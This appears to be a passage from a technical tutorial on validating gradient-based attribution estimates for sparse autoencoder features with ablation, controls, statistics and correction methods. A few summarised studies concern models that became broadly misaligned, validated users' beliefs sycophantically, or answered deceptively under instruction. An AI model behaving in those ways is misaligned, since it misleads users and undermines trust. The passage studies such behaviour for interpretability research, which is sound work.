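|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Links between components | Value on a paired prompt | Logit difference | R² = 0.27 |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE features and error terms in all layers | Value on a paired prompt | Log-probability difference | Generally good in plots, too low in early layers |
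| Templeton and colleagues | All active SAE features in the middle layer | Zero | Logit difference | Correlation of 0.81 |
| Picozzi | Preselected SAE features in a middle layer | Zero | Combination of selected tokens | Rank correlation of 0.987 between absolute values |

An obvious difference is the unit being edited. A link between components carries the entire output of an attention head or other component, while an SAE feature is only one of many contributions to the stream. Changing a link can therefore be a much larger edit, and the first-order approximation is generally less reliable for large edits. The layer also matters, because an edit in the first layer passes through the whole model, while an edit in the middle passes through only half of it.

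In Picozzi's steering experiments, a local approximation became less accurate as the edits grew. Picozzi used quantities from the unaltered run to predict how much more one kind of edit would disturb the output than another. For the smallest edits, the measured ratio of the two disturbances averaged 92% of the prediction across 11 models. For edits ten times as large, the average was 76%, and the percentage fell in every model. These percentages don't carry over to feature ablations because they concern a ratio of disturbances, but the decline illustrates why two tests with different edit sizes can lead to different conclusions.

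The choice of score can matter just as much. Activation alone correlated at only 0.12 with the ablation effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, but had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence in Pythia-410M. The models and statistics differ, but the scores probably explain much of the gap. Removing a strongly active feature usually disturbs the output in some way, and the KL divergence counts any disturbance, while a logit difference counts only changes that affect one token more than the other. High agreement is therefore more impressive when a simple baseline such as activation does badly on the same ablations.

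Syed and colleagues' R² converts to a correlation of 0.52, which is still well below Templeton and colleagues' 0.81. Picozzi's rank correlation isn't comparable with either, because a few badly wrong estimates can lower a Pearson correlation without changing the order. Suppose five features have effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.8, R² is 0.64 and the slope is 0.16. Syed and colleagues found a few links whose effects were greatly overestimated, which would have lowered their R² in this way.

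The correlation between estimated and measured effects depends on which features are in the sample. Suppose the measured effects equal the estimates plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates in the sample have a standard deviation of 3, the expected correlation is 3 / √(3² + 1²), or about 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.45, even with the same errors. The same method can therefore show poor agreement when the ablated features all have similar estimates, and excellent agreement when they include a few with very large effects. Reporting the spread of the estimates and the typical error in the units of the score lets readers see how much the choice of features affects the correlation.

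## Comparing the chosen features with control features

Even when ablation confirms a feature's estimated effect, removing any other active feature might change the score by about as much. Ablating control features shows how large an effect to expect from a similar edit.

Estimates can also be inaccurate and still pick out features with much larger effects than their controls, for example if every estimate is three times too large. Agreement with ablation is therefore evidence that the estimates are accurate, and a comparison with controls tests whether the chosen features have larger effects than other features.

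### What each kind of control can rule out

A large effect can have several explanations, and each kind of control tests a different one.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random features active at the same position | Removing almost any active feature has this effect |
| Features matched on activation, firing rate or edit size | The effect is large only because the feature is strongly active, unusually rare or common, or a large part of the stream |
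| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of this length changes the score as much |
| Features chosen by activation, correlation or a probe | Selection without gradients would have found features that matter as much |
| The same feature on prompts where it should not matter | Removing the feature changes the score whatever the prompt |

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that uses the activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true.

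Random directions are easy to generate, but they are a weak control. In a residual stream with n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. If the gradient has length 2, an edit of length 4 along a random direction has an estimated effect of about 4 × 2 / 64 = 0.125 in magnitude. The same edit along a decoder direction whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.1 has an estimated effect of 0.8. Many ordinary features may have larger estimated effects than random directions, because SAEs learn directions along which the model's activations vary, and later layers are more likely to use those directions.

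Testing the same feature on other prompts, such as the question about the basketball team's biggest rival, checks whether its effect is specific. If the effect is smaller on those prompts, dividing each effect by the feature's activation shows whether the feature was just less active. Suppose the feature has activation 5 and an effect of 1.0 on the original prompts, but activation 0.5 and an effect of 0.1 on the others. Both values are 90% smaller on the other prompts, so the effect per unit of activation is still 0.2, and the score is just as sensitive to the feature.

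### Controls that are never active

Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 100 are active at the edited position. A random set of 16 features from the whole SAE contains 0.1 active ones on average, and ablating about nine in ten such sets leaves the model's output unchanged. Any feature with a nonzero effect will have a larger effect than most of these controls, even if its effect is tiny and typical of active features, so the controls should come from the features that are active where the ablation takes place.

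Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, looked for features behind phenomena such as metaphor and the past tense in Llama-3.1-8B. They set each chosen feature to 0 to suppress the phenomenon and to 10 to enhance it. As a baseline, they made the same changes to 25 randomly chosen features from the same layer. Their SAEs have more than 250,000 features per layer, so even if 1,000 features were active somewhere in a sentence, a random set of 25 would include only about 0.1 active features on average. Setting random features to 0 therefore changes almost nothing. Setting them to 10 does change the stream, so they are a meaningful control for enhancement.

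An empty baseline still has some use when the score comes from generated text. Jing and colleagues had a language model judge whether each phenomenon appeared in the output, then compared how often it was missing after the targeted and the baseline ablations. If it was missing 40% of the time after the targeted ablation and 30% of the time after the baseline, their normalized effect is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.25. The baseline accounts for outputs that would have lacked the phenomenon anyway, but not for the damage that removing an unrelated active feature would do.

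### Matching the size of the edit

Suppose ablating a chosen feature makes an edit of length 4 and has an effect of 0.8, while ablating a control makes an edit of length 1 and has an effect of 0.2. The chosen feature's effect is four times as large, but both effects are 0.2 per unit of length, so the edit's length can explain the whole difference. The chosen feature contributes more to the score on this prompt, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the score is especially sensitive to that feature's direction.

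If a feature's decoder direction has length 1, the length of the edit at one position is the absolute difference between the feature's activation and the reference value. Over several positions, the length of the edit is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths at each position. For example, setting activations of 3 and 4 at two positions to zero is an edit of length 5.

In the Turkish example, the 23rd-ranked feature mattered more than the top-ranked one even though its edit was smaller, so edit size can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues report that the 23rd-ranked feature's edit, of length 24, changed the standardized log-probability by 0.201, while the top-ranked feature's edit, of length 97, changed it by 0.015. Per unit of length, the 23rd-ranked feature's change was about 54 times as large.

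Dividing an effect by the edit's length assumes that effects grow in proportion to the edit, which the nonlinear layers don't guarantee. The result can also depend on how one measures the edit's size. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from a model of brain recordings, although its edits change the input rather than a feature. The paper compares an edit that filters out the alpha rhythm with a sham edit, and measures how much each changes the rate at which the SAE's features are active.

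| Comparison | Average effect of the alpha edit divided by that of the sham |
|---|---|
| Full-strength edits | 7.33 |
| Edits matched on the squared change in the recording | 1.42 |
| Full-strength effects divided by the length of the change in the recording | 1.32 |
| Full-strength effects divided by the energy removed from the spectrum | 0.28 |

Most of the apparent difference between the chosen and control features disappears when the edits are the same size. Dividing each effect by the size of its edit afterwards gives a similar answer with one measure of size but reverses the conclusion with the other. It is safer to choose controls with edits of similar size from the start, or to scale every edit to the same length before running the model. However, scaling tests the model's sensitivity to a direction rather than the effect of removing the whole feature.

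### Matching activation and firing rate

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature that responds to a single token with five random control features from the same SAE that have similar activations. The features and their controls are ablated at the same positions and scored on the same target token. In two families of SAEs, with 2,626 and 4,574 pairs, ablating the single-token features damaged the token's logit more than ablating the controls did. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.56–0.70, where 0 means neither group tends to have larger effects and 1 means the single-token features always do.

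The difference also appeared in every quarter when the features were grouped by activation, from 0.27–0.43 in the weakest quarter to 0.69–0.83 in the strongest, so high activation alone doesn't explain it. However, the controls had almost no effect on the chosen token, and there was little reason to expect one. The result supports the claim that single-token features matter for particular tokens, but not that they matter more for the model's output as a whole.

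Matching features closely to controls usually means leaving some features out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this trade-off in a comparison of accuracy scores between groups of features, without ablation. The method ranks the features in each SAE by firing rate and pairs each tested feature with the nearest unused control, dropping the tested feature if no control lies within a set distance, called a caliper.

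| Largest allowed difference in firing-rate rank | Tested features kept | Remaining difference in firing rate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 100% | 0.715 |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 |

The strictest matching makes the groups nearly equal in firing rate but drops almost half of the tested features, so the conclusion applies only to the rest. This paper reports the results for several calipers, which shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of caliper.

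For ablation on particular prompts, matching control features on activation and edit size usually matters more than matching on overall firing rate, because activation and edit size determine what the ablation removes. Matching on firing rate is also useful when the tested features are all rare or all common, since it helps avoid comparing a feature for one specific name with features for punctuation or grammar. It doesn't ensure that the two groups represent the same kind of content.

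### How many controls a test needs

Suppose a feature has a larger effect than all 19 of its controls. If it were no different from them, each of the 20 features would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 20. In general:

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

If three of 199 control features have an effect at least as large as the chosen feature's, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The comparison should use the absolute values of the effects if the claim is that the feature matters in either direction, and keep the signs if the claim is that it raises the score.

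If we test ten features at a threshold of 0.05 each and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. The smallest possible p with n controls is 1/(n + 1), so each feature needs at least 199 controls. With 199, the feature's effect must be larger than that of every control. With 999, up to four controls could have an effect at least as large as the feature's.

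Ablating control features is practical for a short list of tested features. Ablating 199 controls separately on 50 prompts takes 9,950 forward passes, or about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second each. That covers all ten tested features if they can share the same controls, but the time grows to nearly three hours if each needs its own matched set.

But a prompt may not have 199 suitable active features. One can then loosen the matching, or test the ten features as a group by comparing their average effect with the averages of random groups of ten matched controls. The group comparison is a single test, so 19 random groups are enough for p = 0.05. It supports a claim about the group, but not about each feature in it.

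A study should average each feature's effects over the prompts before ranking the features, since results on related prompts aren't independent. It should also report the effects of both the chosen and control features, because p doesn't measure the size of the difference. A feature whose effect is 0.001 larger than every control's gets the same p as one whose effect is 10 larger.

The single-token study used only five controls for each feature, so no individual feature could have a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17). The evidence comes from pooling thousands of features, which suits a claim about single-token features in general.

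### Why the features need new prompts

Features with the largest estimates will usually have larger effects than random controls on the prompts that produced those estimates. Suppose 2,000 features have no consistent effect, but each feature's average effect over ten prompts varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of these averages will be about 0.34. Ablating that feature on the same ten prompts may well give 0.34 again, because the feature had that average effect on those prompts. Its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

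To avoid selection bias, one chooses the features on one set of prompts and ablates both them and their controls on another. If prompts are scarce, one can divide them into five parts, choose features on four and test them on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. The five selections may contain different features, so the average result describes the selection method more than any single feature.

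The new prompts also need to differ from the original ones in the ways the claim covers. If the claim is about country capitals in general, changing only the country's name in "The capital of France is" doesn't test whether the feature matters with different wording. A random split of prompts made from a few templates has the same weakness, since nearly every template will appear on both sides of the split.

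### Comparing the gradient estimate with other selection rules

Guo and colleagues compared features chosen by the gradient estimate with those chosen by statistics that use only activations and outputs. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE near the middle of the model. Their eleven tasks were country capitals (as free completion and as multiple choice), national languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms (with and without examples in the prompt), last letters, addition, subtraction and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755, after removing ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the selection set.

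One set of tests compared the gradient with a linear probe for predicting the effect of setting a single feature to zero. The probe predicts the answer's log-probability from the stream's component along the feature's decoder direction at the final position. The predicted effect of the ablation is the probe's slope multiplied by the change the ablation makes in that component.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with ablation, gradient | Correlation with ablation, probe |
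|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The sign figures cover only ablations with a nonzero effect. The probe scores below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the final position. In their averages over prompts, the probe and the gradient estimate both gave non-negligible predictions for 331 combinations of a feature and a task, and they agreed in sign for 217 of these, or about two-thirds. Much of the probe's failure therefore comes from ignoring earlier positions.

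On the two Gemma models, the gradient estimate nearly always gave the right direction for a feature's effect, but the correlations show that it was much less reliable about the effect's size. Its average error was still less than half the probe's on both models.

Guo and colleagues also checked how often the feature each measure ranked first had the largest steering effect per unit of edit. They used 28 combinations of model and task in which their statistical test, FDFI, had selected at least two features. FDFI measures a feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features.

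| Size of the steering edit | Gradient estimate | FDFI | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the stream's component along the feature | 28 of 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the maximum activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Choosing at random would be right 3.3 times on average, so FDFI and the probe did no better than chance. The gradient's advantage shrank as the edits got larger, as expected of a first-order approximation. The estimates and the steering tests used the same prompts, so these results don't show that the ranking holds for new prompts.

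Guo and colleagues used the five-part method to test the features on new prompts, except that FDFI's ranking came from the separate selection prompts. For each task, every selection rule chose the same number of features, up to ten, and the researchers ablated each set as a whole. They measured the absolute value of the set's average effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within the task.

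| Rule compared with the gradient estimate | Average advantage of the gradient's sets | 95% interval | Combinations in which the gradient's set had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the score | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test between high and low scores | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation between high and low scores | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 of 28 |
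| Probe slope | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 of 28 |

The exception was Gemma-2-2B, where the sets chosen by FDFI had effects 0.21 larger on average than the gradient's. The difference in average activation also did about as well as the gradient on that model. Over all four models, the interval for FDFI includes zero, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either FDFI or the gradient. The interval for the difference in average activation excludes zero, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons.

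The averages also depend heavily on Gemma-2-9B, where the feature sets chosen by gradient had an average effect of 2.17, compared with 0.31–0.51 on the other models. Still, these sets had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by rank test and by probe slope in every combination of model and task, so a few extreme cases can't explain the difference.

Some of this advantage may come from how the rules form their sets. The gradient rule maximizes the absolute value of the summed estimates, so it selects features that should all push the score in the same direction. A rule based on absolute correlation can mix features that raise the score with features that lower it, and their effects then partly cancel. The test therefore understates how much the individual features in the other sets matter.

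The feature sets chosen by probe slope were also close to a control that edits nothing. They made the smallest edits, and on Gemma-2-2B their average effect was about 0.006, compared with 0.51 for the sets chosen by gradient. Guo and colleagues attribute the small edits to the chosen features rarely being active on new prompts. When they divided the effects by edit size, the sets chosen by gradient still had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope on every model. None of the comparison sets was random, so the experiment shows which selection rules find features with larger effects, but not how those effects compare with the effect of an ordinary active feature.

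The estimates are also less reliable for ablating a whole set than for ablating a single feature. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the estimates for Gemma-2-9B implied that removing either the gradient's ten features or FDFI's would make "Italian" more likely. But removing the gradient's features lowered its probability from 0.622 to 0.593, and removing FDFI's lowered it to 0.562. When Guo and colleagues removed one feature from each set on its own, both effects were close to the estimates.

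### When the test is steering

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the first-order estimate to choose features for steering. Let x be the stream at one token, x̄ its average over many prompts, d a decoder direction of length 1 and g the gradient of the loss on a completion. Their estimate of how much the loss would rise under mean ablation is

−(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

The estimate applies the usual first-order formula to the stream's whole projection on d. It has a minus sign because g is the gradient of a loss. The estimate is averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

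They then subtract the estimate for a second completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour. Suppose one feature has estimates of 0.30 for a misaligned completion and 0.28 for an aligned one, while another has 0.10 and −0.05. The first feature helps both completions about equally, so its difference is only 0.02. The second has a difference of 0.15 and ranks higher. The paired completion therefore acts as a control during selection by removing effects unrelated to the behaviour.

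One case study used 35 such pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In each study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest difference in estimates. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

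They tested both groups by steering against a feature in the misaligned model or towards it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by the estimate could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. A grey band in the plots marks the typical range for random features, but some features will fall outside it by chance. If the band covered 95% of random features, about five in a group of 100 would fall outside it.

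Random features are a fairer control for steering than for ablation, because steering adds a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, whereas ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. But for the same reason, steering can't confirm that a feature contributed to the original completion. Even steering against a feature can subtract more of its direction than was present. The study is good evidence that the estimates help to find features for steering, but it doesn't test how well they predict the effects of ablation.

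The same feature had the largest difference in estimates in both case studies. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature in either group. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it leads to dramatic and aggressive text. Its effect is large compared with that of random features but isn't specific to misalignment.

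### Equal numbers of features can make unequal edits

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablated sets of features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged factual statements. The score was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and they counted how often an ablation changed its sign. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe for truth, and by the average absolute gradient of the score. Their "shared set" contains features near the top of both rankings.

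| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed by ablation |
|---|---|
| A learned selection based on probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| Shared set | 12.1% |
| Probe alignment | 6.1% |
| Gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The random sets match the other sets only in the number of features. The random features come from an SAE with 16,384 features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating the random sets hardly changed the model's next-token predictions. The difference between 12.1% and 0.8% is therefore weak evidence that the shared features matter more than other active features.

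The features most aligned with the probe are a much more informative control. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the stream's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but changed only half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the shared set's larger effect.

Tiwari and colleagues did not multiply the gradient by the activation, so their gradient ranking can include inactive features. This may explain the gradient's result, which therefore may not count against first-order estimates. They did take activation into account when choosing the best set, which fits this explanation. They suggest that the shared set does well because its features are both active and aligned with the probe, but neither of the two rankings behind it uses activation, so the reason for its success is unclear.

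They also repeated the test on new statements, choosing features on one half of the data and ablating them on the other. Ablating the 28 shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features near the top of only the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random features. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the shared features and the probe's features is smaller.

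In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times. Ablating the shared set changed 86 of the "True" answers to "False" (12.1%) and 4 of the "False" answers to "True" (4.4%). Tiwari and colleagues treat the consistent direction of these changes as a sign that the features control the output. The preference for "False" is real, but much weaker than it looks from the raw counts, because there were far more "True" answers to change.

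### Controls in the input

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used image regions as controls. The model classifies photographs into 70 aircraft families, and its SAE has 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to represent recognizable parts, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

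Blurring a chosen patch lowered the correct family's logit by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.080 for a random patch of the same image. Blurring the chosen patch and its neighbours lowered it by 4.503, compared with 1.074 for an equally expanded random region. This larger blur changed 22.0% of the predictions, compared with 4.5% for the random region.

These controls show that the chosen regions matter more than random ones, but not that the SAE features matter, because blurring a region removes everything in it, including whatever activates other features. The random region may also contain less of the aircraft, so a stricter control would be to blur a part of the aircraft identified using another feature.

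Sharma also ablated the features themselves. Setting a chosen feature to zero throughout the image lowered the logit by 0.098 on average, while zeroing a random feature lowered it by 0.000. Neither changed any prediction. Blurring the expanded region had about 46 times the effect of removing the chosen feature, so the importance of a region can greatly overstate the importance of a feature active there.

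Even the difference between 0.098 and 0.000 is hard to interpret, because the chosen features were tested on the patches where they were most active. Sharma does not describe matching the random features on activation, so many of them may have been inactive. Another feature with a similar activation on the same images would be a better control.

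## Finding out why an estimate is wrong and correcting it

Ablating a sample of features shows how large the errors in the estimates are, but not what causes them. If the code is correct, common causes are saturated attention, effects that cancel, and curvature in the later layers. Each of these errors can be corrected, but correcting the estimate for one feature often takes more compute than ablating that feature, so the corrections are mainly useful when a single calculation corrects the estimates for many features.

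### Saturated attention

Softmax converts a head's scores for the available positions into attention weights that add up to 1. With the other scores fixed, the weight on one position is a sigmoid function of that position's score, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.998, and ablating a feature lowers the word's score by 8. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

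Typically, the estimate is near zero even though ablating the feature clearly changes where a head attends. Comparing the attention weights with and without the ablation will show this change.

In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues repair the problem for queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. They recompute the softmax with the changed query or key, and use the linear approximation only for what comes after it:

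estimate = (weights before − weights after) · (gradient of the output score with respect to the weights)

If the output score rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight, the correction raises the estimate in the example from 0.04 to 1.76. Changing one key affects only one position's attention score, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weights are easy to compute. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

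An SAE feature in the residual stream is neither a query nor a key, but ablating it can change the queries and keys of every later head. Extending the fix to features would therefore mean recomputing attention separately for each feature. Ablation is simpler for a short list of features.

### Effects that cancel

A feature's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, putting it at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. A small estimate for a feature with a large direct effect may therefore be far off.

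Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. Take a component in a 24-layer model whose indirect effect passes entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00, blocking the component's own layer reduces it to 0, and blocking any of the other 22 layers leaves it unchanged. GradDrop divides the sum by 23, one less than the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer removes its whole effect. The result, 0.053, is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, so the component is more likely to be selected for ablation.

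GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. It helps find candidates that the first-order estimate missed, but its result has no sign, so it doesn't estimate their ablation effects.

### What AtP\* achieved

The query-key fix and GradDrop together make up the method AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it in 2024 on attention components and MLP neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest effects, including the compute used for the estimates. Plain first-order estimates did better than every method without gradients, such as ablating components in groups and then searching the groups with large effects. AtP\* found some important components that the plain estimates had ranked far too low. For attention components,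 most of the improvement came from the query-key fix.

For neurons, GradDrop helped a lot with three of the worst misses on one prompt. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend the plain estimate for neurons on many prompts.

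These experiments tested only the ranking of components. They provide no evidence about how closely the estimates match the size of the effects, and they didn't include SAE features.

Zhang and Wang later found smaller benefits when they reimplemented AtP\* from its description and tried it on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. The error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9%, but for neurons, measured at the input to their activation function, it fell only from 35.2% to 33.8%. However, Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation changes region, which is not the layer-by-layer procedure in *AtP*. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

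Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used AtP\* to choose which neurons of Gemma-2-9B to ablate. On three tasks, the remaining error was almost the same as when they used the plain estimate, for example 1.286% with AtP\* and 1.292% with the plain estimate. This agrees with the original advice about neurons. The two later papers share two authors, so they aren't independent.

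Kramár and colleagues also devised a check for large effects that the estimates missed. They ablate random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If these averages are 1.30 and 1.25, the component's estimated effect is 0.05. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the list of top candidates. Every run provides information about all the components, but the method assumes that their effects are roughly additive.

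### Curvature in the later layers

Even without saturation or cancellation, the feature's gradient usually changes as its activation moves towards the reference value. Zhang and Wang split the resulting error into two parts. With the sign convention used here:

ablation effect = first-order estimate − ½ Δ · (CΔ) − remainder

C is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives with respect to the activations, and Δ · (CΔ) is a quadratic form that measures curvature along the edit. For small edits, halving the edit cuts the remainder to about an eighth. For a single feature at one position, leaving out the remainder gives a second-order estimate:

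second-order estimate = (a − r) × (g · d) − ½ (a − r)² × c

Here c is the rate at which the feature's gradient, g · d, changes as its activation rises.

In the earlier tanh example, feature 1 has activation 2, a gradient of 0.36 and a reference value of zero. Its gradient falls by 0.33 per unit of activation, so c is −0.33 and the correction is +0.65. This raises the estimate from 0.72 to 1.38, compared with an ablation effect of 1.77.

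The Hessian for a stream with 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million entries, but computing the quadratic form doesn't require building it. A backward pass gives the gradient, whose dot product with Δ is a single number. A second backward pass, from that number, gives the Hessian-vector product CΔ. The dot product of CΔ with Δ is the quadratic form.

Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the correction with the estimate:

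reliability score = |½ Δ · (CΔ)| / |first-order estimate|

A high score suggests a poor estimate, because when the remainder is small, the score is close to the size of the error as a fraction of the estimate. Feature 1 scores 0.91, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag doubtful estimates. Feature 2 scores 0.26 and is not flagged, although its estimate of −0.64 is off by about a third of its size.

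On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used the score to look for estimates with errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates. Estimates were bad for 36% of the flagged components, which implies a rate of about 16% among all components. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest edits or the smallest effects.

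Zhang and Wang propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. But the score contains the same quadratic term as the one-step correction, so calculating the score already gives the correction. The score is instead useful for deciding which features need a method that takes more computation, such as several correction steps or an ablation.

One step is not enough when the score is strongly saturated. In the earlier case where feature 1 has activation 10, the reliability score of 5 is a clear warning, but the second-order estimate is only 0.008, while the ablation effect is 2.15. The curve is so flat at the starting point that its slope and curvature there don't reflect the steep part further along.

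The multi-step form divides the edit into K equal parts, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the results. In theory, the upper bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K². For feature 1 with activation 2, two steps give 0.52 + 1.16 = 1.68, so the error falls from 0.39 to 0.09.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also samples points along the edit, but uses only the gradient at each. The estimate is the size of the edit times the average gradient. For feature 1, the edit takes the activation from 2 to 0. If we split this path in half and sample the midpoint of each half, the gradient is 0.56 at an activation of 1.5 and 1.19 at 0.5. The average is 0.875, so the estimate is 2 × 0.875 = 1.75.

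| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.72 | −0.64 |
| Second-order, one step | 1.38 | −0.48 |
| Second-order, two steps | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, two midpoints | 1.75 | −0.43 |
| Ablation effect | 1.77 | −0.43 |

With activation 10, the estimate for feature 1 is 1.15 using two midpoints and 2.01 using five, while the effect is 2.15. The number of points needed depends on how unevenly the score changes along the path.

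Moving one feature at a time requires a forward and a backward pass at every point, for every feature. This never makes sense as a substitute for ablation, which gives the exact effect in one forward pass. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points per head would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task.

The practical version moves all the features together, so evaluating ten points takes ten forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of features. But the result no longer estimates the effect of ablating one feature while the others stay in place. If both features in the tanh example move from 2 to 0 together, their integrated gradients are 2.41 and 0.21, which add up to the total change in the score, 2.62. The positive value for feature 2 suggests that it raises the score, but ablating it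 alone shows that it lowers the score.

A version that takes less compute averages only two gradients, one on the original prompt and one on the prompt that supplies the reference values. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) used this version in *SAGE* to find where a model processes an attribute, such as a name. They cite earlier evidence that it works about as well as averaging over more points when the two prompts differ only in a small, specific way. It is a sensible upgrade for counterfactual ablation because it adds only one backward pass for all the features. It doesn't apply directly to zero ablation, which has no second prompt.

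### Results for attention heads and neurons

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were the names task, completing a range of years, and factual statements. For the reference value, they used the head's output on a prompt with either the names swapped or one token replaced at random. The error below is the mean absolute error for the five heads with the largest ablation effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads.

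| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
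| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

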